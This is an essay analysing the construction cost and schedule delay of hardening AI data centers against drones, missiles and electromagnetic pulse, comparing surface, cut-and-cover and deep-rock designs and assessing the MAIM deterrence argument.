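A Finnish utility is building a cavern of almost exactly this size. Vantaa Energy's *Varanto* describes a 1.1-million-cubic-meter store for hot water in the bedrock near Helsinki, planned for 2028, that will heat homes. The estimated cost was about $217 million in 2024, according to pv magazine's *Finland to host 90 GWh thermal energy storage system* (2024). That is just under $200 per cubic meter, far below the prices from Singapore and South Dakota:

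| Basis for the price | Dollars per cubic meter | Reservoir for one gigawatt-day |
|---|---|---|
| Varanto, 2024 estimate | 200 | $0.2 billion |
| Jurong oil caverns, in 2026 dollars | 700 | $0.7 billion |
| LBNF excavation contract, in 2026 dollars | 1,250 | $1.3 billion |

Judging by Varanto, digging in good Nordic rock can cost much less than the cavern estimates allow for. But Varanto's cost is still a forecast, and its completion has already been delayed from 2026. Jurong is probably a better guide for ordinary rock, because water, like oil, can be stored directly against the rock.

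All the ordinary cooling equipment for a surface site costs about $1.7 million per megawatt and runs for years. A reservoir that provides one day of cooling costs three-quarters as much at the highest price in the table. The site still needs its coolers to cool the water again afterward, which would take ten days with 10 percent spare cooling capacity.

For most owners, spare coolers are a better purchase. The outdoor equipment consists of many separate units, so a small drone can disable only a few, which crews can replace. Spares equal to 10 percent of the cooling equipment would cost at most $0.2 million per megawatt. A reservoir with a one-hour supply would give operators time to close off broken pipes and switch to undamaged coolers. It would hold 43,000 cubic meters and cost about $0.05 million per megawatt, even at the South Dakota price.

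### What warm-water cooling changes

Newer servers can use much warmer coolant than older ones. Loizeau puts the supply temperature at 30 to 45 degrees Celsius, compared with about 20 degrees for the chilled water in air-cooled facilities. At around 40 degrees, many sites can replace chillers, which work like refrigerators, with dry coolers, which blow outside air over pipes of warm water.

A site without chillers needs less power, so the owner has a smaller power supply to protect. Loizeau gives a ratio of total power to IT power of 1.1 to 1.2 for such sites. If peak demand fell from 1.3 to 1.15 megawatts per megawatt of IT power, the power plant would be about 12 percent smaller. That would save $0.3 million to $0.6 million per megawatt, not counting the savings from a smaller shelter.

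The reservoir can be smaller too. Water that starts at 10 degrees and leaves the servers at 50 has warmed by 40 degrees, so about 520,000 cubic meters, half the original volume, can absorb a day's heat. This works best in winter. When the air is at 35 degrees, dry coolers can't bring the water close to 10, so an owner who wants a cold reservoir all year has to keep some chillers.

Generators inside the boundary reduce this saving. Turbines release most of their waste heat in the exhaust, but engines transfer much of it to their cooling water. If 20 percent of the fuel's energy goes into the cooling water, the reservoir has to be about two-thirds larger.

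Not every liquid-cooled site uses warm water. Fairwater pipes coolant directly to its chips but still relies on what Microsoft calls one of the largest chiller plants in the world. An owner who plans to harden a site would have to choose the water temperature before ordering servers.

### What each boundary costs

The low case below uses drone-proof concrete for the building, the late-2025 price for gas engines and Varanto's price for the reservoir. The high case uses a cavern for the halls, electrical rooms and pumps. It also uses buried substations, the $5 million power plant and the South Dakota price for the reservoir. Both cases protect the generators against drones but not missiles.

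| Million 2026 dollars per megawatt of IT power | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **Servers only** | **0.2** | **0.3** |
| Halls, electrical rooms and pumps | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Substation protection | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| One hour of batteries | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Servers and short-term support** | **1.1** | **1.7** |
| Power plant | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Shelters for the power plant | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Ten days of fuel, with storage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
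| One-day heat reservoir | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Spare coolers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Everything** | **5.7** | **12.1** |

Short-term support adds 9 to 14 percent to the construction cost, excluding chips, while protecting everything adds 48 to 101 percent. If the site would have had its own power plant anyway, the added cost of full protection falls to between $2.9 million and $7.1 million per megawatt, or 24 to 59 percent.

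The power plant and its shelters make up most of the cost of the widest boundary. An owner who accepts that the site will stop when the grid fails can avoid nearly all of that expense and still protect the chips, transformers and pumps, which would take longest or cost most to replace.

### Why small bunkers are a poor guide

Most existing hardened data centers draw a few megawatts, and in a larger one some costs would rise faster than others. Generators, fuel, coolers, pipes and heat storage grow roughly in proportion to power, as does the roof, because more racks need more floor. Outer walls grow more slowly, because a square hall with four times the floor area has only twice the length of wall. Entrances, guard posts and control rooms hardly grow at all.

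An entrance tunnel 500 meters long with a cross-section of 60 square meters would cost about $37.5 million at the South Dakota price of $1,250 per cubic meter. That is $12.5 million per megawatt for a 3-megawatt bunker and about $40,000 per megawatt for a gigawatt site, although a site that large would need several tunnels.

Power and cooling look easy to protect in the small bunker. A single 4.25-megawatt engine can power it, and ten days of fuel fit in a tank of about 230 cubic meters. Absorbing a day's heat would take slightly more water than an Olympic swimming pool holds. All of this can fit behind the same blast door as the servers and costs less than the tunnel.

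A gigawatt site needs about 350 such engines and a million cubic meters of water. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, uses more than 500 engines, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Workers also need constant access to the engines for maintenance. Pandey and colleagues calculate that a two-gigawatt plant built from small engines would need more than 2,000 services a year, or about 40 a week. A bunker would therefore need wide aisles, cranes and room for spare parts, which all add to the volume that must be protected.

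Scaling up the price of a small bunker would therefore far overestimate the shell's cost per megawatt. It would be a more expensive mistake to assume that power and cooling will remain minor items, as they are in the bunker.

Air pollution rules are also harder for large sites to meet, because the limits apply to the whole site rather than to each megawatt. In the United States, a site that could emit more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year faces major permitting requirements. Epoch AI notes that gigawatt-scale diesel generators might reach that amount within a few hours. A small bunker can test its generator every month without coming close to the threshold, but the owner of a gigawatt site would need a permit for a full power plant even if the generators ran only in an emergency.

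## What a longer construction time costs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center $543 million over its life. That is $5.4 million per megawatt, about five times the middle estimate for moving the computer halls, electrical rooms and pumps into a rock cavern. Delay may therefore be the most expensive part of hardening, and an owner could save more by digging early than by finding a cheaper contractor.

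### How quickly surface sites open

Among the large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, and other dates in the range were also forecasts. Epoch AI counts from when satellite images or permits show that crews have begun to clear land or build, so the range excludes most of the time spent seeking land, permits and power. A gigawatt of facility power supports only about 770 megawatts of IT power.

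Owners start using these sites long before construction is finished. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene after 13 months. For a typical American site, Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow 18 months from approval to first operation if owners generate power on site, and 30 months if they wait for a grid connection.

### What excavation and shielding add

Few hardened projects have a well-documented schedule, and none of them is an AI data center.

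| Project | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrino caverns, South Dakota | 192,000 cubic meters of caverns in a deep mine | About 3 years of main excavation, after about 4 years of preparation |
| Jurong Rock Caverns, Singapore | 1.47 million cubic meters of oil storage | About 5 years from contract to opening |
| Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado | Command center inside a mountain | Between 5 and 6 years from first digging to full operation |
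| US Strategic Command headquarters, Nebraska | Two underground levels and a HEMP shield | 4 years planned, nearly 6 needed |
| Rich Banta's commercial data center | Late redesign for EMP protection | 12 months added |

The pace of excavation depends mostly on how many places miners can work at once. In South Dakota, all the rock had to leave through a deep shaft, and miners opened about 64,000 cubic meters of cavern a year. Miners at Jurong averaged nearly 300,000. A gigawatt site would need a million cubic meters for halls, electrical rooms and pumps. Excavating that much would take more than 15 years at the South Dakota pace and about three and a half at the Jurong pace, so the miners would need several entrances.

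A shield takes much less time to build if it is in the original design. The 550 hours of leak tests on a 115-megawatt building would take one crew about 14 weeks and four crews under a month. Welding takes longer, but crews can work on several walls at once. A few extra months is a reasonable guess for a new building, whereas Banta's 12 months reflect a late design change.

### The Strategic Command headquarters

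The new headquarters of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, is the best-documented large building with a HEMP shield. It has about 915,000 square feet of floor, nearly twice as much as one of the buildings at Abilene. An engineer on the project described it as a three-story building inside a steel box inside a foundation (Hignight 2018, *USSTRATCOM's new home nears completion*).

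Congress approved $564 million for a U.S. Strategic Command building of 1.09 million square feet, which the Army Corps of Engineers planned to finish in February 2016. By February 2018 the cost had reached $617 million and the expected completion date was August 2018, 29 months late, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Strategic Command Facility Construction Project* (2018). The official cost increase was 9.4 percent, but the building had also shrunk by 16 percent, so the cost per square foot rose by about 30 percent, from $520 to $674. Furniture, equipment and other contracts brought the total to $1.3 billion.

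The inspector general's account of the delays allows a rough separation of hardening from other causes:

| Cause | Months of delay | Due to hardening? |
|---|---|---|
| Late contract award, after bids came in about $200 million too high | 6 | Partly |
| Leak in the retaining wall around the excavation | 3 | Yes |
| Mold in air ducts | 4–6 | No |
| Repeated rejection of the contractor's plans for a cable tray | 2 | No |
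| Fire started by a welder | Almost 2 | No |
| Shortage of skilled workers | 10 | No |

Hardening partly caused the late award. The first cost estimate assumed that most of the building would be above ground, but after a security assessment the command decided to put two whole levels underground, and the budget never fully accounted for the extra work. The estimators had also used wrong unit prices and had too few staff. The DoD Office of Inspector General does not say how much each problem contributed to the delay.

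The retaining wall is a clearer case, because the building needed it only for the underground levels. The contractor placed the wall's anchors badly, and water and sediment came through. Even this delay came from a construction error, so a better contractor might have avoided it.

The inspector general reviewed construction changes worth a net $37 million. About $2.9 million of this was for work labeled HEMP, $0.6 million was for raising part of the retaining wall, and $4.8 million was for stronger floors, so that damage in one place would not bring down the rest of the building. These three items make up 22 percent of the total. The Corps had expected the floors to cost $380,000, and they also added 59 days to the contract.

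Hardening clearly accounts for about five months of delay, counting the wall and the floors. Many of the HEMP filters also failed inspection in May 2016, but the inspector general assigns no separate delay to them. Most of the remaining delay could have happened at an ordinary office building.

This case doesn't justify adding 29 months to an AI company's schedule, but five months may be too few. A delay is only the time a project runs past its plan, and this plan already allowed four years for construction. Military procurement took even longer, from January 2008, when the command began to define its requirements, to August 2012, when the Corps awarded the contract after 29 amendments to its request for bids. A private owner can skip most of that process but still has to excavate, weld and test.

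### What a year is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the value of a site with Nvidia's GB200 systems over 12 years, including the value of the business that remains afterward. They assumed customers initially pay $10 per hour for each chip, the chips are busy 70 percent of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years. Under these assumptions, the site is worth about $10 billion over its life, after discounting future income by 6 percent a year above inflation.

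At full capacity the site would at first take in nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay costs much less than 12 months of sales because the owner also buys the chips a year later and still receives the income, only later. A simple calculation gives almost the same result as the full model:

$10 billion − ($10 billion ÷ 1.06) ≈ $570 million

The cost is $5.4 million per megawatt of IT power if the 100 megawatts are IT power, and about 15 percent higher if they are facility power.

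At this rate, a delay of about four weeks costs as much as a HEMP shield around the computer halls ($0.4 million per megawatt). A delay of two and a half months costs as much as the premium for putting the halls, electrical rooms and pumps in a cavern ($1.1 million).

A one-year delay would cost $5.4 billion per gigawatt of capacity, and a two-year delay would cost about $11 billion. The cost of a two-year delay is nearly as much as the construction cost without chips and about 42 percent of chip spending.

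This scaling is rough, partly because the model counts money by whole years, so a slightly longer delay can push the chip purchases into the next year. That is why its figure for a six-month delay, $353 million, is well over half the one-year figure. Scaling up from the six-month figure would put the cost of a two-year delay at $14 billion.

Revenue is a larger uncertainty. If it were 5 percent higher, the site would be worth about 8.5 percent more, and the cost of delay would rise by a similar share. The cost of delay would fall if computing became cheaper. The 6 percent rate suits the largest technology companies, but a developer that depends on expensive loans would lose more by waiting.

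Size matters less, because most costs grow in proportion to computing power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think their analysis would be similar for a gigawatt site. But such a site opens in stages, and the figures above assume that every stage is equally late. A flooded access tunnel might delay the whole site, while weak rock in the last cavern would delay only the last hall.

### Before and after the chips arrive

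If the delay comes before the owner buys the chips, the main losses are postponed income and a weaker position against competitors. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every 7 months. If these trends continue, a site designed to match the record but opened two years late would have about a fifth of the new record holder's power and, with the chips originally planned, less than a tenth of its computing capacity. The owner can close part of the gap in computing capacity by buying newer chips.

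An owner who already has the chips does not have that option. Over a five-year life, the chips lose $5.2 million in value per megawatt each year, and interest at 6 percent adds $1.6 million. A gigawatt of idle chips therefore costs the owner about $6.8 billion a year.

Lost sales could be higher, at up to $24 billion a year for a gigawatt, according to the Carnegie figures. The owner might recover some of this by running the chips for longer, but the chips would earn much less once they were old. Lost sales are another way to measure the same loss, so adding them to the $6.8 billion would count it twice.

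HEMP protection creates a particular risk of this kind because the final tests have to wait until the equipment is running. If the filters fail then, as many did in an earlier inspection at Strategic Command, the servers may have to stop while crews replace the filters. With interest, a month of idle chips costs nearly $0.6 million per megawatt, which is more than the shield around the halls costs, so it makes sense to test the filters before the chips arrive.

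Chip deliveries may also become harder to postpone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect AI companies to sign longer contracts with chip designers or produce their own chips, which could fix delivery dates in advance. The chips would then sit in a warehouse if the cavern was late.

### Opening in stages and digging early

Suppose a gigawatt site has ten halls of 100 megawatts each. If all ten open two years late, the delay costs about $11 billion. If they open at even intervals instead, the first 6 months late and the last 24 months late, the average delay is 15 months and the cost falls to $6.8 billion. Opening the halls in stages saves about $4 billion even if the digging is no faster.

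Jurong's pace would be fast enough for this kind of schedule. Once the access tunnels were ready, miners could excavate space for a hall with its electrical rooms and pumps about every four months. Each hall would need its own shield so that engineers could test it while work continued elsewhere. The miners would also need a separate entrance to keep dust and trucks away from the servers.

Opening early has risks. Strategic Command let technicians install computers before the builders had finished, and in January 2018 a worker cut into a live water pipe, which sprayed three racks of equipment for about 10 minutes. The damage came to only $35,250, but three Vera Rubin racks would cost more than $22 million.

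An owner can save even more by digging while waiting for power. Transformers that connect power plants to the grid have average lead times of more than three years, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. The Carnegie model allows only 30 months for a grid connection. Epoch AI assumes that installing and connecting the equipment takes about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. If a cavern needs the same time, miners have about 25 months to finish the first hall without delaying its opening, or about 13 months if the site has its own generators.

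Digging early costs little by comparison. The cavern for the halls, electrical rooms and pumps costs about $1.5 billion per gigawatt (the $1.1 billion premium plus the $0.4 billion the owner saves by not constructing a surface building). At 6 percent interest, paying for it a year sooner adds about $90 million. The larger danger is that the grid connection never comes, leaving the owner with an empty cavern.

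The owner could also put the first chips in ordinary surface halls and their replacements underground four to six years later. This avoids nearly all the delay but leaves the first generation of chips exposed. The United Arab Emirates has chosen a similar approach for its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead with some added protection from air attack. The rest will probably be spread over several locations, and officials are considering putting some of it underground. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. Reuters, which reported the story, could not determine how the changes would affect the cost or schedule.

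### Who can afford to wait

Delay is especially costly for a company that competes to build the best AI models. It loses income, as well as computing power that it could have used to develop its next model. A better model brings in customers and helps with further research, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the advantage of an early start to compound. Their $543 million figure does not include the loss of this advantage, so the cost to such a company could be much higher.

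Strategic Command's 29-month delay was far less damaging because the command had no revenue to lose and could stay in its old headquarters, which still worked despite a history of floods and power failures. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the delays had added $15.7 million to the planned cost of the contract to guard the construction site.

A government may also value the future more highly than a company does. A year's delay reduces a site's value by about 5.7 percent at a discount rate of 6 percent, but only about 2.9 percent at a rate of 3 percent. A state that wants a secure computing center for the next 30 years can reasonably spend two more years building it.

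But a state that wants to lead in AI is in much the same position as a company. Even after the attacks of March 2026, the Emirati government apparently intends to keep building its first gigawatt of data centers above ground. A state that expects an attack soon has another reason to hurry, because a bunker gives no protection until it is finished. It might do better to put concrete around its existing data halls, or to build several smaller sites, than to dig a cavern that opens in five years.

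## The total premium compared with spending on chips

In the middle cases below, shielding a gigawatt site against electromagnetic pulse, or making its buildings drone-proof, adds just under $1 billion, about 3 percent of chip spending. A site in deep rock with its own generators adds about $12 billion, or 47 percent, and delay could raise the total to $19 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the $12 billion pays for the generators and the caverns that hold them.

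### Four designs for one gigawatt

The comparison covers these designs:

- **Pulse shield only:** A steel enclosure surrounds the computer halls of an ordinary building, with filters on the cables. The middle case triples the assumed price of the filters, and the high case also encloses the whole building.
- **Drone-resistant surface building:** In the low case, concrete protects only the halls. The middle case adds the electrical rooms, pumps, substations and spare coolers. The high case covers the whole building and buries the substations.
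- **Cut-and-cover:** The halls, electrical rooms and pumps lie under 3 meters of earth. Generators for the full load stand in drone-proof shelters. The site also has batteries, ten days of fuel, an hour of heat storage, spare coolers and a pulse shield around the halls.
- **Deep rock:** The same rooms and the generators are in caverns, with a full day of heat storage.

Only the earth-covered rooms need a new estimate. A box for 100 megawatts would be 128 meters square and 6.1 meters high. Its concrete, earthwork and waterproofing cost about $0.5 million per megawatt at the prices used for the larger buried building. The middle case doubles this figure to allow for heavier columns and foundations, then subtracts the $0.4 million the owner saves by not building a surface shell. The low case uses the original figure without doubling it, and the high case triples it.

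Where two earlier estimates differ, as they do for generators, the middle case is halfway between them.

| Middle case, million 2026 dollars per megawatt of IT power | Pulse shield | Drone-resistant | Cut-and-cover | Deep rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halls, electrical rooms and pumps, minus savings on the surface | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Pulse shield and filters | 0.8 | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Substation protection | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
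| One hour of batteries | – | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Generators | – | – | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Shelters or caverns for generators | – | – | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Ten days of fuel, with storage | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Heat storage and spare coolers | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **0.8** | **0.9** | **8.7** | **12.2** |

The totals do not include a drone-proof shell for buried rooms, which avoids counting protection twice. A company that already plans to shield its halls against spying can subtract about $0.16 million. The totals also leave out pulse protection for the generators' controls, which has no reliable price.

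Ten days of fuel may be too little, since the National Coordinating Center for Communications recommends at least 30 days for its two highest levels of pulse protection. A 30-day supply would raise the cost of fuel and storage to $0.4 million, which is still small.

Each month of delay costs about $0.45 million per megawatt, at the Carnegie rate of $5.4 million a year. The low cases assume no delay, because the extra work fits within the owner's wait for power. The two-month delay for a shield or a concrete shell is a guess. The six months for cut-and-cover is close to the five months that hardening clearly added at Strategic Command. The 15 months for deep rock is the average delay if the halls open in stages.

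| Design and case | Premium, million dollars per megawatt | Share of construction | Share of chip spending | Months late | Premium with delay | Share of construction | Share of chip spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse shield, low | 0.4 | 3% | 1.4% | 0 | 0.4 | 3% | 1.4% |
| Pulse shield, middle | 0.8 | 7% | 3% | 2 | 1.7 | 14% | 7% |
| Pulse shield, high | 1.9 | 16% | 7% | 6 | 4.6 | 38% | 18% |
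| Drone-resistant, low | 0.2 | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0.2 | 2% | 1% |
| Drone-resistant, middle | 0.9 | 8% | 3% | 2 | 1.8 | 15% | 7% |
| Drone-resistant, high | 1.9 | 16% | 7% | 6 | 4.6 | 38% | 18% |
| Cut-and-cover, low | 5.4 | 45% | 21% | 0 | 5.4 | 45% | 21% |
| Cut-and-cover, middle | 8.7 | 73% | 33% | 6 | 11.4 | 95% | 44% |
| Cut-and-cover, high | 11.7 | 98% | 45% | 12 | 17.1 | 143% | 66% |
| Deep rock, low | 7.3 | 61% | 28% | 0 | 7.3 | 61% | 28% |
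| Deep rock, middle | 12.2 | 102% | 47% | 15 | 19.0 | 158% | 73% |
| Deep rock, high | 20.3 | 169% | 78% | 24 | 31.1 | 259% | 120% |

*Construction is $12 million per megawatt without chips, and chip spending is $26 million.*

The cost of delay is lost value, lost sales included, not money that the owner pays to a contractor.

One outside figure supports the estimate for drone-resistant buildings. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, says that perimeter walls or protection for servers could add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center, according to Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues' *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. If that cost excludes chips, the addition is $0.6 million to $0.8 million per megawatt, slightly below the middle case. If it includes chips, the addition is $1.9 million to $2.7 million per megawatt, at or above the high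 case. The firm has an interest in making protection look affordable, and its list of measures is vague.

The United Arab Emirates may soon provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus will cost $37.9 billion, almost exactly the baseline used here, probably because Epoch used much the same cost model. The Straits Times gives $30 billion, which would be consistent with the baseline if that gigawatt is facility power. The newspaper's sources say the likely additions include blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling. At this scale, the middle version of the drone-resistant design would cost about $0.9 billion. Planners also want interceptors and jammers against drones and missiles, but none of the four designs includes air defenses. They are also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such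 as the military's.

### What hardening costs per year

Upfront percentages make hardening look more expensive than it is, because a building outlasts the chips inside it. Epoch AI therefore converts both costs into annual ones with a capital recovery factor, the share of an upfront cost that the owner must earn each year to repay it with interest over the asset's life. For an interest rate r and a life of n years, the factor is:

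r × (1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Epoch AI uses 0.13 for the facility and 0.24 for servers and network equipment. For comparison, a 10 percent rate gives 0.13 over 15 years and 0.23 over 6 years.

Suppose the extra structure costs $10 million per megawatt and the chips cost $30 million, an upfront ratio of 33 percent. Each year, the structure costs 10 × 0.13 = $1.3 million and the chips cost 30 × 0.24 = $7.2 million, so the annual ratio is 18 percent. With these two factors, the annual ratio is always a little over half the upfront one.

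At the baseline price of $26 million, chips cost $6.2 million per megawatt a year. Epoch AI puts the total cost of owning and running a data center at $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including the building, electricity, staff and taxes.

| Middle case, without delay | Annual premium, million dollars per megawatt | Share of annual chip cost | Share of all annual costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse shield | 0.1 | 2% | 1% |
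| Drone-resistant | 0.1 | 2% | 1% |
| Cut-and-cover | 1.1 | 18% | 13% |
| Deep rock | 1.6 | 25% | 19% |

If the owner spreads the cost of delay over the same period, the deep-rock premium rises from 25 percent to 40 percent of the annual chip cost.

The premium's size relative to chip spending also depends on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's annual total for a gigawatt rises to about $13 billion if IT equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. About $2.3 billion of each total does not depend on the chips. The deep-rock premium is 15 percent of the remaining annual chip cost with a three-year life and 34 percent with a seven-year life. The price of the building therefore matters less to companies that replace their chips quickly.

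Upkeep adds little to the annual cost of a shield. For the command center in its 1980 study, the IIT Research Institute budgeted $142,500 over 20 years to inspect and clean the doors, replace worn ones and retest the shield. That is about 0.7 percent of the shield's price per year, compared with the 13 percent per year needed to repay the cost of building it.

### Can a cavern take later generations of chips?

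The factor of 0.13 is right only if the hardened structure stays useful through about three sets of chips. If a cavern were useless after the first set, the owner would have to pay it off as fast as the chips, and the annual premium for deep rock would be 47 percent of the chip cost instead of 25 percent.

A loss on that scale is unlikely, because the tunnels, generators, fuel tanks and reservoir would work with almost any servers. The parts close to the racks are at greater risk, because new servers may need other voltages, larger pipes, stronger floors or new openings in the pulse shield. If the owner had to replace the shield, filters and batteries with every set of chips, the higher factor would apply to $1.2 million of the premium, and the total would rise from 25 to 28 percent. Making the tunnels and doors larger than the first racks need would cost little and allow for taller or heavier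 racks later.

Denser racks would free some space, but not enough to fit much more power into the same caverns. The halls take up 283 of the 1,000 cubic meters per megawatt assumed for halls, electrical rooms and pumps. If racks became twice as dense, the halls would need only half their space, but the other rooms would still need theirs. The same volume could then hold about 16 percent more power:

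1,000 ÷ (1,000 − 142) ≈ 1.16

The generators need another 3,200 cubic meters per megawatt. Counting them too, the gain falls to about 3 percent.

The owner can still get much more computing from the same power by replacing the chips, which requires no digging. Epoch AI's trends for the largest sites show computing capacity doubling every 7 months and power every 10, so computing per unit of power doubles about every 23 months. If this continues, chips installed after four to six years would do four to eight times as much work as the ones they replace.

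### The argument that burial is too slow and too expensive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage data centers. The threat is weaker if a state can put its data centers out of reach, so the argument depends partly on how much it costs to bury them.

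Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that burying a data center takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that burial takes money away from chips and makes the site hard to expand. The estimates above support some of this, but mostly for a site with an underground power plant.

**Time.** Large surface sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of facility power, so three to five times as long could mean anything from 3 to 18 years. The answer depends on how much rock has to come out. A gigawatt in the deep-rock design needs about 5.3 million cubic meters of caverns:

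| Part of the site | Million cubic meters |
|---|---|
| Halls, electrical rooms and pumps | 1.0 |
| Generators | 3.2 |
| One-day heat reservoir | 1.0 |
| Fuel | 0.1 |

Jurong's miners excavated nearly 300,000 cubic meters a year. At that pace, excavating the whole site would take about 18 years, and excavating only the space for the halls, electrical rooms and pumps would take about three and a half. The delays of 15 to 24 months in the table assume that the owner can run about five excavations of Jurong's size at once, but few places have enough skilled crews for that.

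If a surface site takes two years to build and a deep one takes six to ten, the delay is four to eight years. At the Carnegie study's value of about $100 million per megawatt and its 6 percent discount rate, that delay would cost a gigawatt site $21 billion to $37 billion, more than the caverns and generators cost in any of the cases here. The claim about time is therefore the strongest of the four, though it does not apply to cut-and-cover construction, where excavators can work all over an open pit at once.

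A one-gigawatt data center in deep rock costs about $50 billion in the middle case and $58 billion in the high case, including chips. A deep-rock site would need five or six gigawatts of capacity to cost $300 billion. The same site would cost around $200 billion on the surface, and hardening would account for only a quarter to a third of the $300 billion. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater to become the most expensive site in its database, at over $100 billion. Hardening Fairwater to the middle deep-rock standard would raise its cost to about $132 billion.

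The planned 5-gigawatt Emirati campus comes closer to the claim. At baseline prices, it would cost $190 billion on the surface and about $250 billion in deep rock. "Several hundreds of billions" therefore fairly describes the total cost of a future multi-gigawatt project, but it would mislead readers who took it as the price of the digging. The biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The middle estimate of the premium for putting one gigawatt deep underground is less than 2 percent of that.

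With a fixed budget of $38 billion, an owner can build one gigawatt on the surface, 0.81 gigawatts with cut-and-cover construction, or 0.76 gigawatts in deep rock, so the deep site has 24 percent fewer chips than the surface site. A pulse shield or drone-resistant building reduces the number of chips by only about 2 percent.

This assumes that money limits the project. If the owner cannot get enough chips or power, spending on concrete does not reduce the number of chips it can install. Epoch AI's page on Stargate UAE cites reports that the Emirati company G42, the American company Oracle or both could acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year under export agreements. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks would hold roughly 300,000, if each rack has 72 chips as the GB200 racks do. Filling the site at that rate would take about three years, long enough to do much of the digging. The US government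 has since eased its restrictions, so this limit may no longer apply.

Each additional gigawatt in deep rock requires excavating another 5.3 million cubic meters, or 1 million if the generators, fuel and heat storage stay outside. Power at the leading site has been doubling every 10 months, and no excavation on record could keep up. The owner could still expand computing capacity by installing better chips, which may be enough for a state that wants a secure computing center rather than the largest one.

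### Replies and a later defense

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reply that a determined military program might put hardened data centers underground or in other places that are hard to strike. They see this as one of several reasons to doubt that sabotage would succeed. An attacker unsure of success makes a weaker threat, so even imperfect hardening could weaken deterrence. They do not estimate what the hardening would cost.

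Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that development could continue in hardened underground sites or in computing spread over many places, but also that moving there would take so much time, effort and money that the rival might catch up. Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months. In the middle case, choosing deep rock delays the owner's new site by 15 months without any attack. The two delays are not quite comparable, because the country's existing data centers would keep working during the excavation.

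He also argues that a few nuclear explosions in the upper atmosphere could set AI development back by years, because they would damage the grid as well as the chips. A shield around the halls costs little and would save the most expensive equipment. But the servers would stay idle until power returned, so the cheapest design is not an adequate defense against this threat. The cut-and-cover design might be, but it costs ten times as much.

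In the later defense, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be buried easily, and that defending them would greatly reduce competitiveness. The threat of sabotage would slow a state down even if nobody attacked, because hardening its sites would leave it less to spend on research. Hendrycks and Khoja offer no new figures.

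If only the chips go underground, heat is a bigger problem than size. The halls for a gigawatt occupy less than 300,000 cubic meters, about a fifth of Jurong's oil storage. A reservoir can absorb the heat for a day, but after that the site needs coolers in the open air, where an attacker can reach them. None of the four designs solves this, so even the deep site might have to stop after a day if an attacker destroyed the coolers and their spares. The deep-rock premium pays for chips that survive and a faster restart, but not for unlimited operation under attack.

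### Which assumptions matter most

The table below starts from the middle case for deep rock without delay, at $12.2 million per megawatt, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Premium, million dollars per megawatt | Share of chip spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected boundary | Halls and pulse shield only, to everything | 1.1–12.2 | 4–47% |
| Design threat | Drones, to missiles, with concrete on the surface | 9.4–22.0 | 36–85% |
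| Delay | None, to 24 months | 12.2–23.0 | 47–88% |
| Price of rock caverns | Lowest to highest | 8.8–19.1 | 34–73% |
| Chip price | $40 million to $20 million per megawatt | 12.2 | 31–61% |
| Rack density | Double to half | 12.0–12.5 | 46–48% |

The cost varies elevenfold depending on how much of the site is protected, far more than it varies with any other factor. Protecting the electrical rooms, pumps, substations and batteries along with the halls brings the premium only to about $2.4 million. Most of the increase comes from protecting the power plant too. If a competing data center on the surface would also have its own plant, the premium for deep rock falls from $12.2 million to $8.3 million, or 32 percent of chip spending.

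In the figures for the design threat, everything is still protected, but concrete on the surface replaces the caverns for the rooms and generators. Concrete is cheaper than rock for protection against drones, but nearly twice as expensive against missiles if missile-proof shelters really cost five times as much as drone-proof ones. Owners in the Gulf cannot count on facing only drones. Fattah and colleagues report that in July 2026, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles.

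Delay can nearly double the premium. A slow excavation could take four to eight years, and including that possibility would make the range much wider. An owner can reduce the delay by digging early and opening in stages, but has little control over the rock.

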